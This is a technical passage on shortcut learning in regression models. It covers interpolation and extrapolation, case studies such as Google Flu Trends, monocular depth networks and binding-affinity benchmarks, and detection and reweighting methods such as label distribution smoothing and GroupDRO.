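The target value in an empty cell may or may not appear elsewhere in the training data. If the pass has no pictures at 20 °C but the harbour has hundreds, the model has trained on 20 °C days and only has to recognise one at another site. Reliance on the camera makes this hard. If no camera recorded 20 °C but several recorded 19 and 21 °C, the model has to interpolate between those values. If the training data stop at 30 °C and the test includes 38 °C, it has to extrapolate. Ordinary classification has no equivalent of interpolation or extrapolation, because a class with no training examples has no neighbours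 from which to infer its appearance.

Extrapolation appears to be much harder than interpolation. Xu and colleagues removed some age intervals from the UTKFace training data, along with the youngest and oldest ages. The mean absolute error of ERM was 10.1 years at ages with training data, 13.5 years in the removed intervals between them and 25.7 years at the removed extremes. However, the overall errors of ERM (14.02 years) and the two other methods they tested are identical to those they report for training on a 10% sample of UTKFace, so both sets of results probably come from the same runs. The errors may therefore partly reflect a small training set.

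On the full UTKFace data, the average error of ERM rises as examples become scarcer, from 4.3 years in many-shot cells to 6.2 in medium-shot, 7.2 in few-shot and 9.8 in empty ones. On SkyFinder, it rises in the same order, from 2.3 °C to 5.2 °C. The shortcut may not explain all of the increase, because some of the sparse cells cover very old people or extreme temperatures, which have few pictures whatever the attribute value.

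### Decision thresholds and the size of an error

A classifier can give a shortcut some weight without changing any of its answers. For example, a land background might lower the estimated probability of "waterbird" from 0.95 to 0.60, and the answer would still be "waterbird". In a regression model, giving a shortcut any weight changes some of the predictions.

The two-feature webcam model from the previous section, which relies mostly on the camera's tint, can be used for both tasks. For the classification task, let the answer be "warm" if the predicted temperature is above the mean and "cold" otherwise. Since all the quantities are normal, the error rate follows from the correlation $\rho$ between the prediction and the true temperature, as long as the tint keeps its mean:

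$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

The table compares this error rate with the MSE of the same predictions when the correlation between tint and temperature changes from 0.9 to $r'$.

| Tint at deployment | Wrong on warm or cold | MSE of the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| $r' = 0.9$, as in training | 13% | 0.16 |
| $r' = 0$ | 44% | 1.30 |
| $r' = -0.9$ | 80% | 2.45 |
| $r' = 0$, mean tint up by 5 standard deviations | 50% | 15.6 |
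| *For comparison: scenery only* | 25% | 0.50 |
| *For comparison: no input used* | 50% | 1.00 |

When the tint becomes uninformative, the classifier is still slightly better than guessing, because the model's output retains a little information about whether the day is warm or cold. The same predictions are already worse estimates of the temperature than the mean. When the tint also shifts by 5 standard deviations, the classifier labels almost every picture "warm" and is wrong on half of them, while the squared error of the temperature estimates can grow without limit. The shortcut can still do harm in classification, since the classifier is wrong on four pictures out of five if the correlation reverses.

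The classifier's advantage comes from how its answers are scored. If the evaluation used its probabilities instead of its final answers, a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 would worsen its score.

In *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) prove that whether a model succeeds can depend on how it is scored. They study linear models that have more parameters than training examples and fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights. Depending on the degree of overparameterisation, such a model can succeed at both tasks, fail at both, or classify well while its squared error is no better than that of a constant prediction. The last case is possible because a prediction can shrink towards zero without changing sign. A model that always outputs a tenth of the true value classifies every example correctly as positive or negative,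 but its MSE is 81% of the MSE of always predicting zero. Their theory has no spurious attribute, so it supports the general point about thresholds but does not measure the effect of a shortcut.

Regression is easier than classification in some respects. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) compare the two problems for linear models that look for features with a stable relation to the target. They show that classification needs much stronger restrictions on how the data may change before any method can guarantee good performance on new distributions. A simple case suggests why numbers can be more helpful than labels. If $y = 2x$ and we observe $y$ exactly for inputs between 1 and 2, two points determine the whole line. If we observe only that $y$ is positive for those inputs, we cannot tell where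 below 1 the sign changes.

### ColoredRotatedMNIST

Xu and colleagues' second synthetic dataset, ColoredRotatedMNIST, makes it possible to estimate how much a trained network relies on the shortcut. Each picture shows a handwritten 2, rotated by an angle between 0° and 180°, on a background of one of four colours. In training, each colour is most common in one 45° range: red in 0–45°, blue in 45–90°, green in 90–135° and yellow in 135–180°. Each colour has 450 training pictures in that range and 50 in each of the other three. The test set has 10 pictures per degree for every colour.

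The dataset also shows how much the number of empty cells depends on the width of the intervals. With 45° intervals there are 16 cells, and each has at least 50 training pictures. With one-degree intervals there are 720 cells, of which 540 lie outside the colours' own ranges. The 50 pictures in each sparse range fall at random among 45 cells, so each cell is empty with probability $(44/45)^{50}$, or about 0.33. About 175 of the 540 cells should have no training pictures.

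ERM had an overall mean absolute error of 12.9° on the balanced test set. Xu and colleagues also break the error down by the number of training examples in each cell.

| Cells | Average error | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | 7.5° | 21.3° |
| Medium-shot | 20.2° | 20.8° |
| Few-shot | 15.3° | 91.9° |
| Zero-shot | 13.5° | 74.3° |

Unlike in the real datasets, the average error does not rise steadily as examples become scarcer, and is highest in medium-shot cells. Xu and colleagues write that few-shot and zero-shot groups "suffer the most", which is true of the worst cells but not of the averages.

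The medium-shot figure is probably based on very few cells. The published averages fit one-degree intervals if "many-shot" refers to the 180 cells in the colours' own ranges, which have 10 training pictures each. Combining those cells with about 175 empty ones and counting almost all the rest as few-shot gives the reported overall error of 12.9°. That leaves only a few medium-shot cells, which would also explain why their average and worst errors are so close. The few-shot category would contain over 300 cells, so it would be more likely to include one with a very large error.

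This reading would explain why empty cells do no worse than few-shot ones. For an empty cell one degree wide, the network can usually learn from pictures of the same colour within a degree or two, and it can also learn from another colour's 10 pictures at exactly that angle.

#### How much the network relied on colour

For comparison, a predictor that uses only the background colour would minimise its mean absolute error in training by predicting the median angle for each colour. Red has 600 training pictures, with 10 per degree at the start of the range, so its median is 30°. The medians for blue, green and yellow are 70°, 110° and 150°.

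In training, this predictor has a mean absolute error of about 26.7°, well below the 45° that results from always answering 90°. On the balanced test set, every angle is equally common for every colour, and the error of a fixed answer $c$ is

$$\frac{c^2 + (180 - c)^2}{360}$$

This gives 65° for red and yellow and about 47.2° for blue and green, or 56.1° on average. Always answering 90° still gives 45°, so a model that used only colour would do worse than one that ignored the picture.

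| Mean absolute error on the test set | Colour's own range | Other ranges | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 11.9° | 70.8° | 56.1° |
| Always 90° | 45.0° | 45.0° | 45.0° |
| Trained network | 7.5° | 14.7° | 12.9° |

The network's errors for the separate ranges are correct only if, as above, the many-shot cells are those in the colours' own ranges. Its error of 14.7° outside those ranges is far below the colour-only predictor's 70.8°, so it must have learned much from the digit's shape. All angles are equally common in the training set as a whole, so a network that ignored colour would have about the same error inside and outside a colour's own range. The difference of about 7° indicates that the network also used the background colour as a shortcut to some extent.

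The worst cells suggest that the background colour's influence was uneven. The highest mean squared error in any cell corresponds to a root mean squared error of 111°, so at least one prediction was off by that much or more, possibly because a handwritten 2 looks rather similar upside down. The shape may not show whether the angle is near 0° or 180°, and a red or yellow background would then push the estimate towards one of them.

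## How are such shortcuts detected, and in which real tasks have they been found?

In ColoredRotatedMNIST, the researchers knew about the background colour because they had added it. In most real tasks, nobody knows in advance which attribute a model will use, and nobody can tell from the error on held-out data from the same source. Detecting a shortcut requires finding or creating data in which the link between attribute and target is different. The simplest way to get such data is to wait for the link to change.

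### Testing on later data

Google Flu Trends used the volume of Google searches to estimate the share of doctor visits in the United States that were for influenza-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes this figure from laboratory surveillance, typically with a two-week delay, and Google's engineers built their model to predict it. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) reports that the model's estimates reached more than double the CDC's figures in the winter of 2012–13, and were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between late August 2011 and the start of September 2013.

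An earlier failure shows the shortcut more clearly. For the first version, the engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 CDC data points. With that many candidates, even a one-in-a-million coincidence would turn up about 50 times, and the model used only 45 terms. Many searches also rise and fall with the seasons. The engineers removed some that were obviously unrelated to flu, such as searches about high-school basketball, but the article still calls the result "part flu detector, part winter detector". Winter was the spurious attribute, and the model completely missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which occurred outside the usual flu season.

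The later overestimates are harder to explain. Press coverage may have frightened people into searching for flu in the winter of 2012–13, but that cannot account for two years of errors. According to the article, changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began returning possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. A test on later data can show that some link has changed, but it may not show which one.

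A simple baseline makes such a test more informative. Google Flu Trends had a mean absolute error of 0.486 percentage points, worse than the 0.311 of a projection from older CDC figures. A model that combined the two had an error of 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information about flu.

Later data can also expose a flaw in how researchers constructed the target. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) trained regression models on gene-activity measurements from human cells two days after the start of a genetic intervention. On held-out day-2 data, a ridge regression explained about 36% of the target's variance. On day-7 data, it did worse than a constant prediction, and its rank correlation with the target fell from 0.442 to 0.008. Training on a different cell line from the one used for testing did much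 less harm, with a rank correlation of 0.399.

Shoeibi and colleagues attribute the failure to a change in how gene activity relates to the labels. But their target is the day-7 response minus the day-2 response, and the training inputs are day-2 measurements. A random error that raises a day-2 measurement also lowers the target, so a model can learn a negative relation that is only an artefact of the subtraction. With day-7 inputs, the artefactual relation is positive. The researchers found the same pattern after recomputing the labels to guard against leakage, so the artefact may not fully explain the failure.

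### Changing one cue

Later data usually differ from the training data in many ways at once, so researchers who suspect a particular cue can test it by changing only that cue in the input.

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, did this with four neural networks that estimate distance from a single photograph. They used pictures from KITTI, a collection of street scenes from a camera on top of a car. Such pictures offer two main cues to how far away another car is. The first is its apparent size. If $H$ is the car's real height, $h$ its height in the image and $f$ the focal length of the camera, the distance is

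$$Z = \frac{f\,H}{h}$$

The second cue is the vertical position of the point where the car touches the road. If this point lies at height $y$ in the image, the horizon at $y_h$, and the camera is $Y$ metres above the ground, then

$$Z = \frac{f\,Y}{y - y_h}$$

The first formula requires knowing how big cars are. The second requires a flat road and a camera whose height and tilt are known.

In ordinary pictures, a car's size and position both indicate its distance, so a network's accuracy doesn't show which cue it uses. Van Dijk and de Croon tested four networks by cutting cars out of some pictures and pasting them into others, at one to three times their original distance. They changed both size and position in one set of pictures, as perspective requires, only the position in another, and only the size in a third. When only the position changed, the networks could still estimate the distance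 roughly. When only the size changed, all four kept giving the same distance, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size, as long as its wheels touched the road at the same point.

Vertical position is a good cue as long as the camera stays where it was in training. Suppose a network has learned to estimate distances from a camera 1.6 m above the road, and is then used on a lorry with the camera at 2.4 m. By the second formula, all its estimates will be a third too short, so it will place a car 30 m away at 20 m.

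A tilt of the camera has a similar effect. The researchers imitated a tilt of two or three degrees by cropping the pictures up to 30 pixels higher or lower. All four networks detected the tilt but underestimated it. In the depth maps of one network, MonoDepth, the horizon moved only 71% as far as it should have. Suppose $fY$ is 1,200, so that a car 60 m away touches the road 20 pixels below the horizon. If the horizon moves by 10 pixels and the network corrects for only 7.1 of them, it will estimate the car's distance as 52 or 70 m, depending on the direction of the tilt. This calculation assumes that the network makes the same partial correction for cars as for the road, but the experiment did confirm that a tilt changes the estimated distance to obstacles.

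In an earlier version of the study, which covered only MonoDepth, van Dijk and de Croon tested other cues. Converting the images to greyscale raised the average relative error only from 12.4% to 13.0%, so colour hardly mattered. Replacing every object with a flat patch in the average colour of its class raised the error to 24.4%. They also pasted a fridge and a dog into street scenes, and the network treated both as flat road. When they added a dark shadow underneath, the network detected both objects. Nearly all cars in KITTI have such a shadow, and the network had apparently learned to rely on it to detect obstacles.

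This kind of test works only if someone suspects the right cue, and the altered pictures may be unlike anything the model would receive in use. When a tiny car is shown with its wheels in the foreground, its position and size give conflicting cues to its distance. The networks' estimates followed position, but size may still play a part when the cues agree. In fact, MonoDepth's estimates became more variable when size no longer changed with distance.

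*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead uses rendered scenes, in which the experimenter can set depth, size and position independently. The models only decide which of two objects is closer. For existing pictures with sensor measurements of depth, the study sorts pairs of objects by whether a cue points to the closer object or the farther one. This sorting would also work for a regression model and needs no image editing, but the cue must be misleading in some of the pictures.

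### Removing the input that should matter

One test for shortcuts is to remove the core features. If the model predicts almost as well without them, most of its accuracy must come from something else. Researchers have used this test on models that predict binding affinity, which is how strongly a small molecule, called a ligand, attaches to a protein. Affinity is usually expressed in pK, a logarithmic scale on which a difference of one unit means a tenfold difference in binding strength. Because affinity depends on how the ligand and protein fit together, a model given only the ligand should predict it much less accurately.

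Most such models train on PDBbind, a database of about 19,000 protein–ligand complexes with measured affinities, and many researchers test them on CASF2016, a benchmark of 285 complexes. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network called GEMS on PDBbind and obtained a root mean squared error of 1.22 on this benchmark. A version given no information about the protein had an error of 1.42. The correlations and errors that the paper reports for several models imply that a constant prediction would have an error of about 2.2. The ligand alone was therefore enough to achieve over 80% of the full model's reduction in mean squared error relative to a constant prediction.

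Part of the reason was data leakage. Graber and colleagues compared the 3D structures of the training and test complexes and found nearly 600 very similar pairs, involving 49% of the test complexes. They also wrote a simple program that predicts a complex's affinity by averaging the affinities of the five training complexes with the most similar ligands. It used no information about the protein and had an error of 1.54. Recognising the ligand was a shortcut, and the benchmark could not reveal it because so many test complexes closely resembled training complexes.

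The researchers then removed the overlap. They excluded a training complex if its protein, ligand and ligand position all resembled those of a test complex and the affinities differed by no more than one unit. They also excluded complexes whose ligand was nearly identical to one in the test set. These two steps removed 4% of the training data. They removed another 7.8% because many training complexes were near-copies of each other. The resulting dataset is called PDBbind CleanSplit.

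| Root mean squared error on CASF2016, in pK units | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar ligands | 1.54 | 1.71 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| GEMS | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| Pafnucy | 1.05 | 1.48 |

Pafnucy, a network from 2018, was the most accurate model in the table when trained on PDBbind. When it was trained on CleanSplit instead, its error rose by over 40%, almost to that of the simple search.

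Graber and colleagues write that GEMS needs the protein to predict accurately on CleanSplit, which they say suggests "a genuine understanding of protein–ligand interactions". Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Without the protein, GEMS still has an error of 1.57, well below the 2.2 of a constant prediction, and achieves about three quarters of the full model's improvement over that baseline. Some of this improvement may be legitimate. For example, a large ligand has more points of contact and may bind more strongly to many proteins. The test shows how much a model could achieve without the core features, but not whether the other cues will still be predictive in deployment.

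Other studies of affinity models support this conclusion. Volkov, Turk and colleagues (2022), in *On the Frustration to Predict Binding Affinities from Protein-Ligand Structures*, found that explicitly describing the contacts between protein and ligand gave no advantage over describing the ligand or the protein alone. *From Proteins to Ligands* reports that the models it examined learned mainly from the ligand. *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* notes that all the proteins in PDBbind's standard test set, and about 30% of the ligands, also occur in the training data. Before CleanSplit, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) had split the database in a new way and retrained four prediction methods on it, in *Leak Proof PDBBind*.

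Models that predict binding affinity differ in whether they depend more on the protein or the ligand. *Spatio-temporal learning from molecular dynamics simulations for protein–ligand binding affinity prediction* compares networks trained on complete complexes with networks trained on only the protein or only the ligand. For Densenucy, the correlation between predicted and measured affinity was 0.08 lower with the ligand alone than with the complete complex, and 0.27 lower with the protein alone. For Pafnucy, the differences were 0.13 and 0.11.

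### Letting the model act

Some regression models output actions, such as the speed of a car or the movement of a robot arm. Engineers can train them on recordings of human operators and test their outputs against other recordings. This test can miss a serious shortcut, because the recorded input reflects what the human did a moment earlier.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A ten-minute recording of a drive has 6,000 frames, ten per second. The driver cruises at 10 m/s and stops ten times, taking four seconds each to brake and to speed up again. A model has to predict the speed in each frame from the camera picture and the speed in the previous frame. If it ignores the picture and repeats the previous speed, it is off by 0.25 m/s in the 800 frames where the speed changes and right in all the others, so its mean absolute error is 0.033 m/s. A model that recognises every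 traffic light but is always off by 0.1 m/s would have three times the error.

When the first model controls the car, it repeats its own last speed forever, so it either drives through every red light at 10 m/s or never leaves the kerb. The previous speed is a spurious attribute under the formal definition. In the recording, a car close to a red light has usually slowed down already, because a human was driving. When the model drives, the car arrives at the light at full speed, a combination of attribute and target that hardly occurs in the training data.

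The same test works in a simulator or with a robot arm. Suppose all recordings of opening a drawer were made in a laboratory with a wooden table, and all recordings of lifting a cup were made in a laboratory with a white table. A robot that has learned to choose its movement based on the table will reach for a drawer when someone puts a cup on the wooden table.

A model can drive badly for reasons other than a shortcut. Small errors take the car into positions that no human driver recorded, where the model makes further errors. To test whether the previous speed is acting as a shortcut, researchers can retrain the model without that input. If the new version has a larger error on the recordings but drives better, the previous speed was probably the problem.

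### When the attribute is recorded

If the data include the suspected attribute, such as the camera that took each picture, a plot and two comparisons offer a more systematic way to detect a shortcut.

The plot shows the signed error (the prediction minus the true value) against the target, with a separate curve for each value of the attribute. A shortcut based on the attribute makes these curves differ. For the two-feature webcam model from earlier, the average error for a camera with tint $s$ at true temperature $y$ is $0.76\,s - 0.84\,y$, so the line depends on the camera's tint. Its predictions for two cameras whose tints are one standard deviation below and above the average differ by about 15 °C on days with the same true temperature. A model that uses only the scenery has an average error of $-0.50\,y$, which is the same line for every camera. Both models' lines slope downwards because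 their estimates are too high on cold days and too low on warm ones. This happens whenever a model has to predict from noisy evidence, and it is not a sign of a shortcut.

The temperature at which each camera's line crosses zero also helps distinguish a shortcut from poor image quality. A blurred camera gives weaker evidence, so its line may be steeper even if the model ignores the camera's identity. That line will still cross zero near the overall mean temperature. If the model uses a shortcut, each line crosses zero near the temperature that was usual for its own camera. Plots of absolute error hide this difference because they don't show whether a prediction was too high or too low.

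The first check compares the error on ordinary held-out data with the error on a balanced test set. In the webcam example, the mean squared error rises from 0.16 to 1.30 for the model with the shortcut and stays at 0.50 for the model without it. If researchers can't collect a balanced test set, they can give more weight to test pictures from rare combinations of camera and temperature, but the result then depends heavily on a few pictures. With four combinations, a picture from one that holds 1% of the test data has to count 25 times as much as usual. Weighting can't help with combinations that have no pictures, so the comparison has to stay within the range of temperatures that several cameras share.

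The second comparison is with a model that receives only the attribute. In the example, predicting from the tint alone gives a training error of 0.19, nearly as low as the full model's 0.16, so the tint could account for most of the full model's accuracy. If the attribute-only model does no better than predicting a constant, the attribute is of little use as a shortcut on its own. This comparison shows only that a shortcut is available, and the plot or the balanced test is needed to determine whether the model uses it.

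### Separating a shortcut from a shortage of data

If the plot shows large errors for warm days at the mountain pass, which are very rare in the training set, the model may be relying on the skyline. It may also have seen too few such pictures, or the pictures may be hard to judge, for instance because of haze. Xu and colleagues found that rarity alone does not reliably predict large errors. In ColoredRotatedMNIST, the network remained accurate in some ranges with few training pictures and failed sharply in others.

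The standard way to separate these causes is to retrain the model on a dataset of the same size in which the attribute and the target are independent. The invented counts below, for the pass and the harbour, illustrate this control and two variants.

| Training set | Pass, cold | Pass, warm | Harbour, cold | Harbour, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| Decorrelated, same size | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
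| Enlarged, same link | 9,500 | 500 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Decorrelated by removal | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The original and decorrelated sets each have 2,000 pictures, half of them warm. If the error on warm pictures from the pass is still high after retraining, those pictures are probably hard for any model. If it falls, the link between site and temperature probably caused the original error. However, the decorrelated set also has 500 warm pictures from the pass, up from 50, so a shortage of examples could also have caused it.

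The enlarged set also has 500 warm pictures from the pass, but it keeps the original link. If a model trained on it still makes larger errors on those pictures than one trained on the decorrelated set, a lack of examples can't explain the difference. The two-feature model predicts this outcome, because more data of the same kind do not reduce the weight on the tint.

Few projects have ten times as much data in reserve, but the test in the last row needs no new pictures because it only removes some from the common cells. No cell gains any examples, so if the error at the pass falls, the shortcut must have caused at least part of that error. If the error rises, the result is inconclusive, since the model has lost 90% of its training data. In all these comparisons, the temperature intervals have to be narrow enough that no link remains within a cell.

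The work on binding affinity includes a test close to the last control. Of the 285 test complexes, 144 had no close relatives in PDBbind even before the filtering. On these, Graber and colleagues measured an error of 1.48 for GEMS trained on PDBbind and 1.37 for GEMS trained on the smaller CleanSplit. They also found that removing the 1,451 near-copies within the training set consistently improved the test results. A shortage of data cannot explain these improvements, since both came from training on less data. However, they did not balance a recorded attribute, so the result shows that the near-copies did harm but does not identify a particular shortcut.

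A full control is impossible for many real datasets. For example, if a camera never recorded a warm day, the training set can't include warm pictures from it. Researchers can instead limit the control to temperatures that several cameras recorded, or use synthetic images.

### When the attribute is unknown

All the procedures in the last two sections require a record of the attribute. Xu and colleagues limit their study to attributes that are available during training and leave partly observed or unknown ones to future work. Three kinds of method can help find an unknown attribute, but each misses some.

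#### Attribution

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, used one to find artificial shortcuts. They added a spike at the start of every training series in one of two classes and left the test data unchanged. On one dataset, this reduced a network's test accuracy from 90% to 49%. To detect the spike, they calculated how strongly the training loss responds to each point in the series, averaged this over a class, and measured the share of the total that comes from the point with the strongest response. A high share means the network depends on a single point.

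With a threshold of 0.15, the method found the affected class in 19 of 24 datasets and flagged none of the networks trained on the original data. The highest score among those unaffected networks was 0.146, just below the threshold, so false alarms on other datasets seem likely.

The method needs a change to work for regression. In classification, the loss always pushes the output in the same direction for examples of one class, so the effects of a spike add up. In regression, some predictions are too high and others too low, so the effects can cancel. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the average response of the loss to any input is exactly zero over the training set, however strongly the model relies on that input. It is better to measure how the prediction responds. In the webcam example, this gives the model's weights, 0.16 for the scenery and 0.76 for the tint.

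*GRIPHIN*, a model for binding affinity, uses a method called integrated gradients to highlight the regions around a protein that influence its prediction. The method compares the input $x$ with a reference input $x'$ and adds up the response of the prediction along the straight path between them:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

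The contributions of all the inputs add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so they explain why a prediction differs from the one for the reference. They therefore depend on which reference is chosen. In the webcam example, the contribution of the tint is $0.76\,(s - s')$. This makes the shortcut easy to see when the reference is an average picture from all cameras, but the contribution is zero when the reference is another picture from the same camera.

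Attribution shows what a model relies on, but a person still has to judge whether that reliance is a mistake. This is easiest when the inputs have names. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions a model that predicted product quality in sheet-metal manufacturing mainly from the production speed, although the forces on the metal were what mattered. An engineer could spot this in a list of sensors. The judgment is harder with images. A depth network may respond to the same pixels around a car whether it uses the car's position or its size, so a heat map could look correct in both cases. A heat map also can't highlight a tint that covers the whole picture, because the tint has no specific location.

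#### Searching for subsets with high error

Another approach is to group the test examples, for instance by how similar their representations are inside the network, and look for groups with unusually large errors. A person can then inspect those examples and try to find what they have in common.

On ordinary held-out data, this search can miss even a strong shortcut. The webcam model uses the tint optimally for its training distribution, so its average error is zero for every tint, and grouping the pictures by camera would not expose the shortcut. Large errors occur only on days that are very unusual for their camera, and the data may not include any. With a correlation of 0.9, the temperature is more than 20 °C above the usual value for the tint in only about two pictures per million. Real data have more exceptions than this idealised example, but the difficulty is the same.

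A large search also produces false alarms. The SkyFinder data have nearly 3,700 combinations of camera and one-degree interval. If each had a 5% chance of looking suspicious by accident, about 185 would. Researchers should check any group they find on examples that were not used in the search.

#### Predictive uncertainty

Some regression models give a range along with each prediction, but this range may not widen when a shortcut stops working. In the webcam example, the model's training errors have a standard deviation of 4.0 °C, so it would give a 95% range of about ±8 °C for every picture. If the tint becomes unrelated to temperature, the range stays the same but contains the true temperature only about half the time.

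Comparing several models doesn't necessarily reveal a shortcut. If they all train on large samples of the same data, their weights all end up close to 0.16 and 0.76, so their predictions agree even when they are wrong.

Methods that look for unusual inputs can detect some changes. If a new make of camera has a tint five standard deviations redder than before, these methods will flag every picture. If the cameras stay the same and only their link to the temperature changes, each tint and each scene is still within the usual range, and only the combinations are new. These are easier to detect in a batch than in a single picture. If the correlation between scenery and tint falls from 0.64 in training to zero at deployment, a hundred pictures are enough to detect the drop, without any thermometer readings. But this works only if the monitoring software tracks the tint, and it would also raise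 an alarm for a model that ignores the tint.

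## Does reweighting the training data remove the shortcut?

Reweighting can remove a shortcut if every combination of attribute and target has enough training examples and the model cannot fit all of them exactly. A model trained with ERM relies on an attribute because the attribute helps predict the target. Reweighting makes some examples count for more in the training loss, so that attribute and target become independent in the weighted data and the attribute no longer helps.

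The weights that achieve this are

$$w_i = \frac{p(a_i)\,p(y_i)}{p(a_i,\,y_i)}$$

Each example's weight is the share its combination of attribute and target would have if the two were independent, divided by the share that combination has in the training data. The invented webcam data has 950 cold and 50 warm pictures from the mountain pass, and 50 cold and 950 warm pictures from the harbour. Warm pictures from the pass make up 2.5% of the data but would make up 25% under independence, so each gets a weight of 10. Cold pictures from the pass each get a weight of 0.53.

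### Inverse and square-root weights

When the attribute values and the targets are each evenly spread, as in this example, the formula amounts to inverse-frequency weighting, which divides by the number of examples in the cell. A milder version divides by the square root of that number. A warm picture from the pass counts 19 times as much as a cold one under inverse-frequency weighting, and 4.4 times as much under the square-root version.

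The earlier two-feature model can show how reweighting affects the shortcut. The attribute is now the site instead of the camera's tint, and every cold picture is one standard deviation below the mean temperature and every warm one is one above. The correlation between site and temperature is exactly 0.9, so ordinary training gives the same weights as before, 0.16 on the scenery and 0.76 on the attribute.

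| Weighting | Warm share of the pass's total weight | Model's weight on scenery | Model's weight on site | MSE on balanced data | Effective number of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.30 | 2,000 |
| Square-root | 19% | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 1,436 |
| Inverse | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 380 |

Inverse weights remove the shortcut completely, and the model reaches 0.50, the most it can achieve from the scenery alone. Square-root weights only reduce the correlation from 0.90 to 0.63, so the model still relies on the site, though about half as much.

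Reweighting also makes the estimates noisier. The last column shows the effective number of pictures, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, a standard estimate of how many equally weighted examples would give equally stable results. With inverse weights, half of the total weight falls on 100 of the 2,000 pictures, and the estimates become as noisy as if there were 380 pictures.

The weights must depend on the attribute and the target together. Half of these pictures are warm and half are cold, so weights based only on how common each temperature is would all be equal and change nothing. Weights based only on how common each angle is would also change nothing for the four-colour digits, because every angle is equally common overall.

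### Label distribution smoothing

Because nearby target values inform each other, Yang and colleagues proposed label distribution smoothing (LDS), which replaces the count at each target value with a weighted average of the counts around it:

$$\tilde{p}(y') = \int k(y, y')\,p(y)\,dy$$

Here $p(y)$ is the number of training examples at $y$, and the kernel $k$, which can be a bell curve, gives more weight to values close to $y'$. Reweighting then divides each example's loss by $\tilde{p}$ or its square root.

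Suppose a webcam archive has two pictures at 17 °C and 100 each at 16 and 18 °C, but only two each at 37, 38 and 39 °C. Plain inverse weighting gives pictures at 17 °C and 38 °C the same weight. With a kernel that gives half its weight to the value itself and a quarter to each neighbour, the smoothed counts are 51 and 2, so a picture at 38 °C counts about 25 times as much as one at 17 °C. This is sensible because a model can estimate 17 °C from the pictures at 16 and 18 °C.

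*RankSim* (2022) notes that another method, DenseLoss, also uses a smoothed density. According to the *Survey on Imbalanced Data, Representation Learning and SEP Forecasting* (2023), a kernel that is too narrow leads to overfitting, and one that is too wide smooths away real differences. Weighting by inverse density also produces very large weights where the density is very small. *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) points out that Yang and colleagues had to clip the density separately for each dataset to avoid extreme values.

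In its original form, label distribution smoothing (LDS) corrects for an uneven target distribution without using the attribute, so it leaves a shortcut in place whenever the overall target distribution is flat.

### GroupDRO

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, sets the weights during training according to the errors the model makes. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* introduced the version that is now standard. It looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest possible average loss:

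$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; L_g(\theta)$$

In practice the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and alternates between two steps. One step adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. The other raises the weights of groups with high losses:

$$q_g \;\leftarrow\; \frac{q_g\,e^{\nu L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_{h}\,e^{\nu L_{h}}}$$

In the webcam example, the unweighted model has a mean squared error of 0.03 on cold pictures from the pass and 2.57 on warm ones. With a step size $\nu$ of 0.01, the value Xu and colleagues used, each GroupDRO update raises the weight of the warm group relative to the cold one by 2.6%. If the gap in error stayed the same, the ratio would double every 27 updates, but the gap shrinks as the model shifts from the site to the scenery. It closes when the model's weights are 0.50 on the scenery and 0 on the site, and all four groups then have an error of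 0.50. This is the same model that inverse weighting produces.

Whether reweighting removes the shortcut depends on how the groups are defined. If each camera is one group, the pass and the harbour both have an average error of 0.16, so GroupDRO never changes their weights. Each group has to combine a value of the attribute, here the camera, with an interval of the target.

GroupDRO also depends on all groups being equally difficult. If one camera has a fogged lens, the model will make large errors on its images even if it ignores which camera took them. GroupDRO would keep raising that camera's weight, because it responds to the size of the loss, not its cause. Inverse weighting uses only group counts, so it may emphasise a rare group that the model already predicts well.

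When the loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley, some fixed set of weights gives the same model as GroupDRO, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. A neural network's loss is not convex, so fixed weights may not be able to match GroupDRO. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* gives a two-point example where GroupDRO keeps the worst loss at 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives a worst loss of 1.0.

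A low training loss may also be misleading for a small group, because a model can fit three pictures almost perfectly and still do badly on new pictures of the same kind. The same paper adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a constant that the researcher tunes. The addition for a group of one picture is therefore ten times the addition for a group of 100. On Waterbirds this raised the worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. But the smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training pictures, whereas many cells in a regression dataset have one or two, so GroupDRO may put most of its weight on a single picture.

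### L-MDS and F-MDS

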